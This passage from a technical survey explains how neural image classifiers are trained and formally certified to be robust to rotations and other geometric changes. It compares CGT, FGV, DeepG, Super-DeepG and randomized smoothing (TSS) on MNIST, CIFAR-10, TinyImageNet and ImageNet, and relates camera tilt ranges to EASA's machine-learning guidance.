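| PGD | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

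Augmentation mainly removes real failures. It cut the attack's success from 52% to 4% but left almost half of the images undecided. Training on noise without shifted images barely reduced the attack's success. Adding PGD to augmentation reduced the undecided share to 22%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the enclosing set resembles a rotated or shifted image with pixel noise added, so a network that tolerates noise also tolerates the slack in the bounds.

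Mohapatra and colleagues' rotation experiments fit this explanation. Adversarial training on pixel noise lowered the average certified angle of their fully connected MNIST network only from 46.2° to 45.5°, but lowered the average angle at which grid search first found a wrong label from 51.4° to 46.0°. The network became slightly less robust to rotation, but the proofs covered nearly all of its remaining robustness.

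Training on worst-case bounds can greatly reduce accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network with 558,000 neurons, trained with DiffAI, classified only 40.2% of unaltered images correctly. DeepG proved the property at ±2° for 82.2% of the correctly classified images in its sample, and even intervals proved it for 77.8%. The smaller network from the previous section, trained with PGD, had an accuracy of 83.8%, and DeepG proved the property for 91.1%. Multiplying each network's accuracy by the percentage DeepG proved gives a certified accuracy of roughly 33% for the DiffAI network and 76% for the PGD network.

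### What CGT adds to the loss

DiffAI and PGD train against noise of the same size in every pixel. CGT, or Certified Geometric Training, uses FGV's bounds for the rotation itself. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which is low when the correct class scores well above the others. Yang and colleagues start from an ideal loss with two parts:

L = κ · ℓ(f(x), c) + (1 − κ)/K · Σ ℓ(f̂ₖ, c).

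The first part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x with correct class c. The sum runs over the K pieces of the range. For each piece, f̂ₖ contains FGV's worst-case scores, the lowest for class c and the highest for every other class. The weight κ balances ordinary accuracy against provability.

Computing this loss would mean checking thousands of pieces for every image at every step. CGT therefore picks one random angle θ each time and checks only a narrow piece around it:

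L = κ · ℓ(f(R_θ x), c) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(f̂[θ − ν, θ + ν], c).

Over many steps, the random angles cover the whole range. Training begins with the ordinary loss alone. Then κ falls from 1 to 0.5 while the half-width ν grows from zero to its final value, so that training gets harder gradually.

Yang and colleagues compared CGT with three alternatives on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, and used FGV to check every network. All four methods trained on rotated images.

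| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy with FGV | Training time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated images only | 83.7% | 0.04% | 5.1 s |
| With PGD noise | 76.7% | 38.8% | 7.5 s |
| With interval bounds for uniform noise | 62.2% | 46.4% | 5.4 s |
| CGT | 80.5% | 63.2% | 6.1 s |

CGT lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly, by 3.2 points compared with augmentation alone, but it makes proofs possible for most of the test set. Bounds for uniform noise are a poor substitute, presumably because they require robustness in pixels that rotation barely changes.

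The width of the training pieces affects the balance between clean and certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10 with rotation of up to 2° and shearing of up to 2%, widening the pieces from the size used in the proofs to the paper's chosen setting raised certified accuracy from 45.6% to 51.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.5% to 70.1%. At the widest setting tested, clean accuracy fell to 66.6%. Certified accuracy also fell slightly, to 50.8%, because a misclassified image can't count as certified.

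A low certified accuracy may be due more to the verifier than to the network. For MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels, FGV certified 0% of images on a network trained with PGD and augmentation, while DeepG had certified 77% on a network with the same architecture and similar training. FGV certified 89.8% on a network trained with CGT.

Yang and colleagues concluded that training a network for proofs (CGT) and checking it with a fast, imprecise verifier (FGV) works better than applying a precise verifier to other networks. Their best evidence is from MNIST, where CGT and FGV certified 92.6% for ±5° rotation combined with changes in size, contrast and brightness, compared with 34% for DeepG. For ±30° rotation alone, they reported 94.2% against DeepG's 86%, but DeepG reaches 98% when the rotation range is split into narrower pieces. For CIFAR-10 at ±10°, both approaches certified 65 of the same 100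 images, although the CGT network had higher clean accuracy.

CGT can also train a network that outputs a number instead of a label. Yang and colleagues used it to predict steering angles from 66×200 road images rotated by up to 2°. CGT reduced the average width of the proved range of steering angles from 180°, which covers every possible output, to 5.4°. The network's ordinary error was also 5.4°, lower than the 6.1° from standard training but higher than the 4.9° from dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Certified training seems to have reduced overfitting here, so it did not lower accuracy as it usually does.

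### Super-DeepG: fewer pieces with better lines

Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, published Super-DeepG in April 2026. They want to verify networks that detect runways, and they kept DeepG's lines because intervals lose too much precision on networks without special training. They replaced the linear program that fits each line and the search that corrects it, because both run poorly on a GPU.

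A short calculation replaces the linear program. The best lower line must touch at least one of the sampled values, since otherwise it could move up and reduce every gap. Suppose it passes through sample p, where the angle is φ_p and the pixel's value is v_p. Only the slope w remains to be chosen. To stay below the samples on both sides, it has to satisfy

max over k before p of (v_p − v_k)/(φ_p − φ_k) ≤ w ≤ min over k after p of (v_k − v_p)/(φ_k − φ_p).

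If φ_p is below the average sampled angle, the highest permitted slope gives the smallest average gap, and if it is above the average, the lowest does. The paper reverses these two cases, which must be a mistake, because there would then be no slope to choose for the first sample. Super-DeepG tries every sample as p and keeps the best line.

This works on DeepG's five-sample example. The sampled angles are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, with an average of 0.38, and the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The slopes from the first sample to the later ones are −0.10, −0.20, −0.475 and −0.90. Since w can be at most the lowest of these, the line is 1.07 − 0.90φ, the same one the linear program found. For the second sample, w would have to be at least −0.10 and at most −1.06, so no valid line passes through it. The third and fourth samples fail in the same way, and the fifth gives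 the same line as the first.

The line still needs a correction for angles between the samples. DeepG repeatedly splits whichever interval might contain the largest violation, so each step depends on the last, and different pixels need different numbers of steps. This is awkward for a GPU, which is fastest when every pixel goes through the same operations. Super-DeepG instead divides each piece into N equal cells, evaluates all the pixels at the centre of every cell, and allows for the most they can change before the cell's edge. To match DeepG's tolerance ε on a piece of width h, it needs

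N ≥ Kh/(2ε),

where K limits how fast the gap between line and pixel can change. The earlier count of 89 equal intervals for DeepG's example pixel follows from this formula. A fixed mesh evaluates many angles that DeepG's search would skip, but the GPU can process them together.

The formula also shows that narrower pieces add no work at this stage. For a given tolerance, halving h doubles the number of pieces but halves the number of cells in each, so the total number of cells over the range stays the same. The extra computation comes from running the network verifier on more pieces.

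Super-DeepG serves as a network's first layer and takes the angle as input, as in the angle encoding. The verifier is either CROWN, which works much like DeepPoly, or a faster variant that uses intervals for part of the analysis. Unlike the rotation layer of Mohapatra and colleagues, Super-DeepG gives the verifier precomputed linear bounds on each pixel's value.

### How much faster, and on which networks

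For MNIST at ±30° with 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98% of the images in 0.40 seconds each, while DeepG took 210.72 seconds to certify 98%. With 6° pieces, both certified 86%, even though Super-DeepG used a mesh of 14,500 cells per piece, compared with about 250 in the run with 1° pieces. Narrower pieces therefore helped far more than a finer correction. Using more than ten samples per line brought no significant gain. The two-line method of Batten and colleagues had certified 91% in 28.3 seconds.

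The 526-fold speed-up compares a GPU with a 20-core processor, and Cohen and colleagues note that DeepG ran more slowly for them than in its original paper. This could greatly affect the measured speed-up on CIFAR-10. For ±10° rotations, they timed DeepG at 2,390 seconds per image, while Yang and colleagues had measured 78 seconds on other hardware. Both runs certified 65% of images. Super-DeepG took 7.58 seconds with settings matched to DeepG's. If the two DeepG runs were comparable, Super-DeepG was about 10 times faster by Yang and colleagues' timing and 315 times faster by Cohen and colleagues' timing. With fewer samples, Super-DeepG took 1.90 seconds.

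On the same PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, FGV could not catch up by using more pieces.

| Verifier | Width of each piece | Number of pieces | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1,000,000 | 23% | 44.40 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10,000,000 | 23% | 443.00 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 s |

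FGV's plateau at 23% is odd because, in exact arithmetic, small enough pieces would let it prove the property for every image on which the margin stays positive. As a piece shrinks to a single angle, its box shrinks to a single image, and the score intervals narrow to the actual scores. Super-DeepG's proofs show that the margin stays positive on at least 65 images, if both programs rotate the images in the same way, so the 23% reflects a limit of FGV rather than of the network. Rounding error could explain the last row, where a piece moves no source point by more than a millionth of a pixel. But FGV also stalls on MNIST, at 70% against Super-DeepG's 98%, with pieces more than a hundred times wider.

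The two tools' results are much closer on networks trained with CGT. For CIFAR-10 at ±10°, FGV certified 63.2% of images in 1.04 seconds with 100,000 pieces, and Super-DeepG certified 63.1% in 0.97 seconds with 1,600. For MNIST at ±30°, FGV was about 85 times faster at the same certified accuracy. Interval bounds can therefore be enough for a developer who controls the training, while linear bounds are more useful to someone who receives a finished network.

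### The ±5° property on TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet is the largest image-classification dataset on which either tool has proved the ±5° property. Yang and colleagues used 56×56 crops with three colour channels, so each image has 9,408 numbers, compared with 784 for a digit image. The table gives the results for three networks. The seven-layer network and the larger WideResNet were trained with CGT, while the third network, from the 2024 verification competition, had no geometric training.

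| Network | Verifier | Pieces | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, CGT | FGV | 10,000 | 26.0% | 13.1% | 0.79 s |
| Seven layers, CGT | Super-DeepG | 125 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 1.28 s |
| WideResNet, CGT | FGV | 10,000 | 32.2% | 17.4% | 1.01 s |
| Competition network | FGV | 50,000 | 59.0% | 10.0% | 10 to 11 s |
| Competition network | Super-DeepG | 500 | 59.0% | 18.0% | 3.73 s |

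The WideResNet time comes from a machine with four newer GPUs, so it is not comparable with the others. When Cohen and colleagues tried 100,000 pieces with FGV on the competition network, the GPU ran out of memory.

In the first two rows, FGV uses pieces 0.001° wide that take about 0.08 milliseconds each, while Super-DeepG uses pieces 0.08° wide that take about 10 milliseconds each. Super-DeepG needs 80 times fewer pieces but takes about 130 times as long on each, so FGV finishes sooner on this network.

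Low clean accuracy accounts for most of the shortfall on the CGT networks. The seven-layer network misclassifies 74% of the images before rotation, so no verifier can certify them. FGV proved the property for about half of the rest. The proportion is similar for the WideResNet, at 54% of correctly classified images, and its certified accuracy is higher mainly because it classifies more images correctly.

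The competition network, by contrast, classifies 59 of its 100 test images correctly, but Super-DeepG left 41 of these unproved. Its certified accuracy of 18% is slightly higher than the WideResNet's 17.4%, but with only 100 images the sampling error is about 4 points either way. The difference in clean accuracy is far too large to be due to chance, so the network without geometric training is clearly better for anyone who also cares about ordinary performance.

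An image may go unproved because it has a real counterexample or because the bounds are too loose. Super-DeepG certified eight more images than FGV on the competition network, so at least eight of the images FGV left undecided were robust. Super-DeepG also certified a much larger share of images on that network for smaller movements, with 48% for shearing of up to 2% and 36% for scaling of up to 2%. A 5° rotation moves each pixel about four times as far as 2% scaling. Larger movements produce both more real failures and looser bounds, so these results don't show how much each contributes.

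The certified accuracies of 13.1% and 13.0% for the seven-layer CGT network are close because Cohen and colleagues chose Super-DeepG's piece width to match FGV's result. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that both tools have found nearly all the robust images. Yang and colleagues found that even narrower pieces helped FGV little on TinyImageNet. This is not good evidence that the network itself is the limit, because FGV also stalled at 23% on a CIFAR-10 network with at least 65% robust images.

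An attack would help settle the undecided images, as it did for CIFAR-10 at ±10°, where only one remained. The certified accuracies are lower limits, and because neither group reports an attack on these TinyImageNet networks, the clean accuracies are the only published upper limits. For the competition network, the share of images that satisfy the ±5° property could be anywhere from 18% to 59%.

Full ImageNet photographs and the networks that classify them well are much larger still. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, check geometric changes on ImageNet networks with up to 152 layers and on vision transformers. Their method, H²V, searches for the lowest margin and refines an estimate of how fast the margin can change, so it resembles GeoRobust more than FGV or Super-DeepG. They prove that its answers are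 sound under certain conditions. Outside those conditions, the search can settle on a local minimum and lead the method to report a false property as true, although they found no such error on a large set of benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues class H²V as unsound and leave it out of their comparison.

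## A statistical certificate for ±30° on ImageNet

GeoRobust and H²V both handled full ImageNet photographs by estimating how fast a network's margin can change. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) avoids this estimate by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to an image many times and takes the label the network returns most often. For this smoothed classifier, *TSS* certified the label of 30.4% of ImageNet test images under every rotation from −30° to 30°. The certificates are statistical, and each has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

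### The majority label under noise

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, the base network, which can be any black box. To classify an image x, a program adds a random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It runs f on the noisy image, repeats this with fresh noise and counts the labels. The smoothed classifier g returns the most probable one:

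g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is the noise.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this label can't change within a certain ℓ2 distance of x. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If f returns class c for at least a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g returns c for every image closer to x than

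R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed number falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64.

The formula comes from the case where a flat boundary separates the images that f labels c from all others. If the noise carries x across the boundary 10% of the time, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. If x moves straight towards the boundary, about 75% of its noisy copies still get the label c after a distance of 0.3, and half do at 0.64, where x lies on the boundary. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical hypothesis testing, implies that this is the worst case, meaning that no other arrangement of labels with the same share of noisy copies labelled c at x loses the majority for c sooner.

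At a distance d from x, the share is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This limits how fast the vote can change for any network. GeoRobust only estimated such a limit.

The full theorem also uses an upper limit q on the share of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If no other class gets more than 2% of the votes, the radius in the example rises from 0.64 to 0.83. Setting q = 1 − p gives the shorter formula, which Li and colleagues use in their procedure for rotations.

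The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 194. Ordinary networks are inaccurate on such noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives this as the reason smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly, and describes the usual remedy of training the base network on noisy images.

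### Estimating the share

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the program estimates it by sampling, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also explains. Suppose 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label c. The true share is probably near 0.91 but could be lower, so the program uses a lower limit as p. A standard confidence calculation puts this limit at about 0.90, with a risk of at most 0.1% that the true share is below it.

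The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the label c, the lower limit is 0.9993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.6.

### Why random angles are not enough

Since a rotation has only one parameter, it seems more natural to randomize the angle than 150,528 pixel values. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extends the theorem to random rotations. The method rotates the image by angles drawn from a normal distribution and takes the majority label. If rotating by γ and then by β always equals rotating once by γ + β, the majority label stays the same for all rotations smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), now measured in degrees. With σ = 30° and p = 0.9, the radius is 38°, so one majority vote would cover the whole ±30° range.

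Rotations with interpolation don't add up like this. Li and colleagues point out that two turns of 15° give a slightly different image from one turn of 30°, because the program interpolates twice. The white bar from the earlier sections shows how large the difference can be. After a 5° turn, the pixel in row 13, column 23 falls from 1 to 0.17. Turning the image back by 5° brings it to 0.86 rather than 1, because the program averages pixels that are already averages.

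This breaks the proof. The share p comes from a vote over the images R_β x. When the input is R_γ x, the vote runs over the images R_β R_γ x instead. The theorem assumes that each of these is x rotated by β + γ. The second interpolation means that this is generally false, so p no longer bounds how often the base network mislabels the images R_β R_γ x.

Interpolation makes rotation much harder to certify than changes that combine into a single change of the same kind. Two Gaussian blurs, for example, make one stronger blur, and two whole-pixel shifts make one longer shift if the program fills the gaps by reflecting the image at its border. Li and colleagues call such changes "resolvable" and certify them directly. For brightness changes of up to 40% on ImageNet, they certified 70.0% of the images, with a clean accuracy of 72.2%.

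Random rotation can still be a good defence without a proof. Fischer and colleagues applied it to an ordinary ImageNet network, using 1,000 rotated copies per prediction. Their attack tried 100 random angles of up to 30° for each image and kept the worst. Accuracy on the attacked images was 56% for the base network and 76% for the smoothed version. However, they appear to have chosen the worst angle by its effect on the base network, so an attack aimed at the smoothed version might do better.

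### How TSS covers the range

For rotation, Transformation-Specific Smoothing (TSS) again uses noise on the pixels. The guarantee for pixel noise covers additive changes, as *Position* (2025) notes. Any rotated image equals another rotated image plus some difference, so the guarantee applies if that difference is within the ℓ2 radius.

A single radius around the unrotated image covers very little. Suppose the white bar runs from column 3 to column 24. Turning it by 1° moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.73, so a radius of 0.64 covers turns of just under 0.9° in either direction. TSS therefore places a series of balls along the curve of rotated images:

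1. Choose N evenly spaced angles α₁, …, α_N from −30° to 30°.
2. Compute an upper bound M on the distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest of the N rotated images.
3. Rotate x by each chosen angle, take a vote over noisy copies, and compute the radius R_i.
4. Certify the image if the correct class wins every vote and M is smaller than every R_i.

In symbols, M has to satisfy

M ≥ max over θ of min over i of ‖R_θ x − R_{α_i} x‖₂.

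Any rotation in the range lies within M of one of the N rotated images. M is smaller than that image's radius, so g labels the rotation correctly.

If the radius were 0.64 at every angle, the chosen angles for the white bar could be up to 1.7° apart, and about 36 would cover the range. A photograph has much more detail, much of it further from the centre, so the angles have to be closer together.

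### Bounding the distance between angles

Like DeepG's pixel bounds, M also has to hold between the angles that the program measures. Li and colleagues divide each gap between neighbouring chosen angles into small steps of width h and compute the squared distance at both ends of every step. Inside a step, the squared distance is at most

(average of the two end values) + L · h,

where L is a limit on how fast the squared distance can change. They derive L from the rotation formula by adding up one term for each pixel:

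2 · d · (largest difference between neighbouring source pixels) · (largest source pixel value).

Here d is the pixel's distance from the centre, and the source pixels are the old pixels that its source point passes over as the rotation goes from one chosen angle to the next. The term is large when the pixel is far from the centre and its source point passes over a sharp edge.

The small steps take little compute because they don't run the network. In an example for CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues use 556 chosen angles and place 200 points in each gap, for about 110,000 rotations. Computing M takes less than 2 seconds per image with ten parallel processes. Taking a vote over 10,000 noisy copies at each of these rotations would require more than a billion network runs, while voting only at the 556 chosen angles requires at most 5.6 million. Because M doesn't depend on the network, a developer can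 compute it once for a test set and reuse it for other networks.

TSS also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This discards about a fifth of the picture, but it makes the choice of padding irrelevant, because a rotation never brings anything from outside the circle into it. It also prevents the sudden jumps in pixel value that padding can cause, which would have ruined the bound on M. The certified property therefore applies to images with a circular mask.

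To save network runs, Li and colleagues draw the noisy copies in batches and check the radius after each batch. They move on to the next angle once the radius is provably larger than M, and give up on the image if any angle still fails after about 10,000 copies. Repeated checks raise the risk of error, because each one gives a lucky sample another chance to pass. But a false certificate requires a lucky sample at an angle where the true radius is too small, and the risk at each check is only 0.1% divided by N, the number of angles. For ImageNet the batches contain 128 copies, which allows 79 checks per angle, so the total risk stays within 0.1% as long as there are at least 79 angles.

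### What TSS certified

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, with an error risk of 0.1% per image. The base network had 110 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. The attacks in the table started from up to 100 angles for each image, and the column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack reached.

| Dataset and range | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
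|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 0.12 | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 0.05 | 83.2% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 53 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 0.05 | 82.6% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 141 s |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 0.5 | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% | 2,358 s |

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier labelled 231 of the 500 images correctly without rotation. It kept the correct label for 189 under attack, and TSS certified 152. That leaves 37 images (7.4%) undecided, compared with 41% for Super-DeepG on TinyImageNet, where no attack was used to reduce the number. Since the ±30° range includes ±5°, at least 30.4% of the images also satisfy the ±5° property, provided it refers to the smoothed classifier and the masked image.

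These certificates took 39 minutes per image on one graphics card with a 24-core processor. At that rate, the 500 images would take almost two weeks.

The larger drawback is lower accuracy. The smoothed classifier labeled 46.2% of the unrotated photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. Under attack, the two were almost equal, at 37.8% for the smoothed classifier and 37.0% for the ordinary network. So on ImageNet, smoothing made a proof possible but hardly improved resistance to rotation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this exception and attribute it partly to the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ±30°, smoothing raised accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 69.2%.

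Both clean and certified accuracy depend strongly on the amount of noise, σ. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose to 55.6% but certified accuracy fell to 9.8%, because the radius shrinks with σ and is often too small to cover the gaps between angles. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 32.2% and certified accuracy 20.0%. More closely spaced angles would reduce M and should help at σ = 0.25, but each extra angle needs another vote.

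Combining rotation with other changes costs surprisingly little. Allowing brightness to vary by 20% as well lowered the certified accuracy on ImageNet from 30.4% to 26.8%. For this, the classifier also applies random brightness changes, with standard deviation σ_b, before it votes. For brightness shifts of up to b₀, the radius then has to exceed

√(M² + (σ · b₀/σ_b)²)

instead of M. On ImageNet, σ is 0.5 and both b₀ and σ_b are 0.2, so if M were 0.6, the required radius would rise to 0.78. The procedure needs no additional grid of brightness values, whereas DeepG had to split every range it combined.

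For CIFAR-10 at ±10°, the 70.6% is slightly higher than the 65% that DeepG and Super-DeepG reached with linear pixel bounds. The comparison is loose because the networks differ and because those verifiers prove the property with certainty, for a network that classifies each image in a single run.

### What the certificate promises

A TSS certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, g. If a developer certifies g but deploys the base network alone to save time, the certificate doesn't cover the base network's predictions.

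The 0.1% is the risk that sampling produces a false certificate, not the share of angles at which the label may change. Unless a sampling error made the certificate false, the label stays the same at every angle within ±30°. Over 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. The risk comes from the noise that the program draws, so a developer can reduce it by drawing more samples.

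A deployed program can also return the wrong label despite the certificate. The certificate guarantees that the correct class has the highest probability under noise, but the program classifies only a finite number of noisy copies and takes a vote. If the correct class has a 52% share at some angle and one other class has the remaining 48%, the wrong class gets more votes about 31% of the time with 100 copies, and almost never with 10,000. A program can also abstain when the vote is too close, as Fischer and colleagues' does. A reliable prediction still takes hundreds or thousands of network runs, which may be too slow for a camera that needs several answers a second.

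### When the received image may already be rotated

TSS certifies a known test image against every rotation of it. A deployed system, however, receives an image x′ that someone may already have rotated by an unknown angle γ, and it never sees the original x. Fischer and colleagues want such a system to certify that it gives x′ the same label it would give x.

For changes to individual pixels, this is no harder than the usual question. If x′ is within distance r of x, then x is within distance r of x′, so a proof for the ball of radius r around x′ also covers x.

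For rotations, this argument fails because of interpolation. A developer could prove that the label stays the same when x′ is rotated by any further angle up to 10°. This proof would cover the original image x if rotating x′ back by γ reproduced x, but the result is only a blurred version of x. In the white-bar example, the pixel that was 1 in the original becomes 0.86. Since x is generally not among the rotations of x′, the proof doesn't show that x has the same label.

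Fischer and colleagues close the gap with two layers of smoothing. The outer layer votes over random rotations. Each voter is itself a smoothed classifier, which votes over pixel noise and has a certified ℓ2 radius. Suppose that turning twice and turning once by the sum always give images within a distance E of each other:

‖R_β R_γ x − R_{β+γ} x‖₂ ≤ E.

If the inner radius is at least E, both images get the same label. The rotations then affect the outer vote as if they added up, so the theorem for random angles applies.

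The remaining problem is to find E without seeing x. Fischer and colleagues compute an interval for each pixel of the original, so that the intervals together include every image that could have produced x′. For example, if a received pixel has the value 0.9, one original pixel might have a weight of 70% in it and three others a combined weight of 30%. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so the three others add at most 0.3, and the main one must be at least (0.9 − 0.3)/0.7 ≈ 0.86. Each original pixel influences several received ones, and combining their constraints narrows its interval. Fischer and colleagues also split the range of possible angles into pieces, and the program can often rule out a piece because no original fits x′ at those angles.

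They tested this on 3,000 MNIST images that an attack had rotated by up to 10°. The smoothed classifier labelled 98% of them correctly, and for 76% of those, or about 74% of all the attacked images, it could certify that the original has the same label. Each image needed 2,000 random rotations with 200 noisy copies of each, or 400,000 network runs, and took about 46 seconds.

The paper reports no such individual certificates for ImageNet. Its ImageNet experiment estimates E in advance from training images, so the guarantee applies to a typical image rather than to the one received. Computing the worst case over all angles also took too much computation, so the experiment used the largest error among ten random angles. The resulting certificate holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random, which is a weaker guarantee than the property here requires. The smoothed classifier's accuracy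 was 23%, and half of the certified ranges were below about ±16°.

The paper's introduction reports a provable robust accuracy of 73% for rotations of up to ±30° on Restricted ImageNet, an easier version of ImageNet with ten classes. This probably overstates the result, because 73% is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier, and a quarter of its certified ranges were about ±12° or less. The Restricted ImageNet result also relies on the error estimate from random angles.

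A developer comparing classifiers before release has the original test images and can use TSS. Justifying a particular answer from a deployed system requires the second kind of certificate, which Fischer and colleagues did not provide for large photographs.

### Results since 2021

It is unclear whether anyone has improved on 30.4% certified accuracy for ±30° on ImageNet. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to changes that TSS cannot handle, but its certified accuracy for rotation is slightly lower than that of TSS. The paper suggests this is because Li and colleagues derived a tighter bound on how fast a rotated image can change. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certified 46% of ImageNet images for a combination of brightness changes and shifts, compared with 2% for TSS. Unlike rotation, brightness changes and whole-pixel shifts don't involve interpolation, so the improvement may not carry over.

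*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) develops tighter confidence limits for the vote shares, which could improve TSS indirectly. Its ImageNet experiments use the same noise level, number of copies and error risk as TSS did, but certify only ℓ2 changes. Tighter limits would give a larger radius from the same number of copies, so TSS could use fewer angles. Better training for noisy images would also help, since 269 of the 500 ImageNet photographs failed before any rotation.

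*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces pixel noise with generated views of the object in a radar image. This improved accuracy under attack and also on unaltered images, where pixel noise usually lowers it. But the evidence for robustness comes from attacks, and a certificate for rotation would still need a bound on how the classifier behaves between the generated views.

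## Camera rotation for traffic signs and runways

Ranges such as ±10° and ±30° are useful for comparing verifiers, but in the earlier cases they aren't tied to a particular use. A developer whose classifier gets its images from a real camera can base the range on how far that camera may tilt. Image rotation is only part of the problem, though, because a camera can also turn in directions that change the perspective.

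### From operating conditions to a range of angles

Estornell and colleagues, who verify controllers that act on images, start with a range of physical states. In one example, the first joint of a two-link mechanical arm can be at any angle from 45° to 50°. They treat the arm's rotation as a rotation of its part of the image, so 5° of uncertainty about the joint angle becomes a 5° range of rotations for that part. The second link has its own transformation because it turns about its own joint and also moves with the end of the first link.

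The same approach works for a camera on a car. Suppose the mount may sit up to 1° off level, the car may lean up to 3° in a bend, and a traffic sign may hang up to 1° crooked on its post (these figures are invented). In the worst case these angles add up and the sign appears rotated by 5°, so the property must cover rotations from −5° to 5°.

The ±5° range is relative to an upright view, and a test photograph may not be upright. If the sign appears turned by 2° in the photograph, the property should cover rotations of the photograph from −7° to 3°. A range of ±5° around the photograph would leave out some views that can occur and include others that can't.

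When a vehicle leans, the camera's picture shifts as well as rotates. If the camera points 10° below the vehicle's long axis, a 5° lean about that axis turns the camera by about 4.9° around its own line of sight and by 0.9° to the side. If the camera sits 1.5 m above the axis, the lean also moves it sideways by 13 cm. A single tolerance for the vehicle's lean therefore gives ranges for several changes to the image.

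### What the aviation guidance asks

Issue 02 of the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects from a company that seeks approval for machine learning. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work together with one. Much of the paper refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which the developer designs the system.

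Under objective LM-12, the company has to verify that the trained model is stable throughout the ODD under input fluctuations that can be anticipated in operation, such as sensor noise. The checks have to include edge and corner cases as well as normal ones. Objective LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog. A camera tilt that the ODD allows seems to fit LM-12 better, although EASA doesn't mention tilt in either objective.

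EASA describes formal methods as a promising way to meet LM-13, but notes that they currently appear "limited to local evaluations". It also suggests using optimisation tools to search for inputs that the model misclassifies, then retraining it on them. A counterexample to a rotation property could be one of these inputs.

Two further objectives, IMP-09 and IMP-10, repeat the stability and robustness checks for the inference model, the converted version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Conversion can change the arithmetic, so a proof about the trained network doesn't automatically apply to the converted one. Under objective IMP-06, the company has to show that the conversion preserved the properties it relies on, and EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal ones.

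None of these objectives sets an angle or a required share of proved images. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools or methods a developer should use to meet EASA's objectives. A company that wants to use a ±5° proof as evidence would have to justify both the range and the method.

The guidance isn't binding yet. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). A proposed Issue 03 followed in June 2026. The comment period on the proposed rules closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

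### Roll, pitch and yaw

A camera can rotate about three axes. Roll turns it about its line of sight, like a head tilting towards one shoulder. Pitch tips it up or down, and yaw turns it left or right.

Durand and colleagues, at the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, derive how each movement changes the image. A roll rotates the image in its plane, exactly as in the running example, whatever the focal length of the lens. The centre of rotation is the point where the camera's line of sight meets the image. In a real camera this may not be the exact middle of the image, so a developer should take it from the camera's calibration.

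Pitch and yaw change the perspective. When the camera turns to the right, the scene slides left across the image, and one side of a square sign becomes slightly taller than the other. No combination of rotation, scaling and shearing can make the two sides unequal, because those changes keep parallel lines parallel.

### The homography of a flat scene

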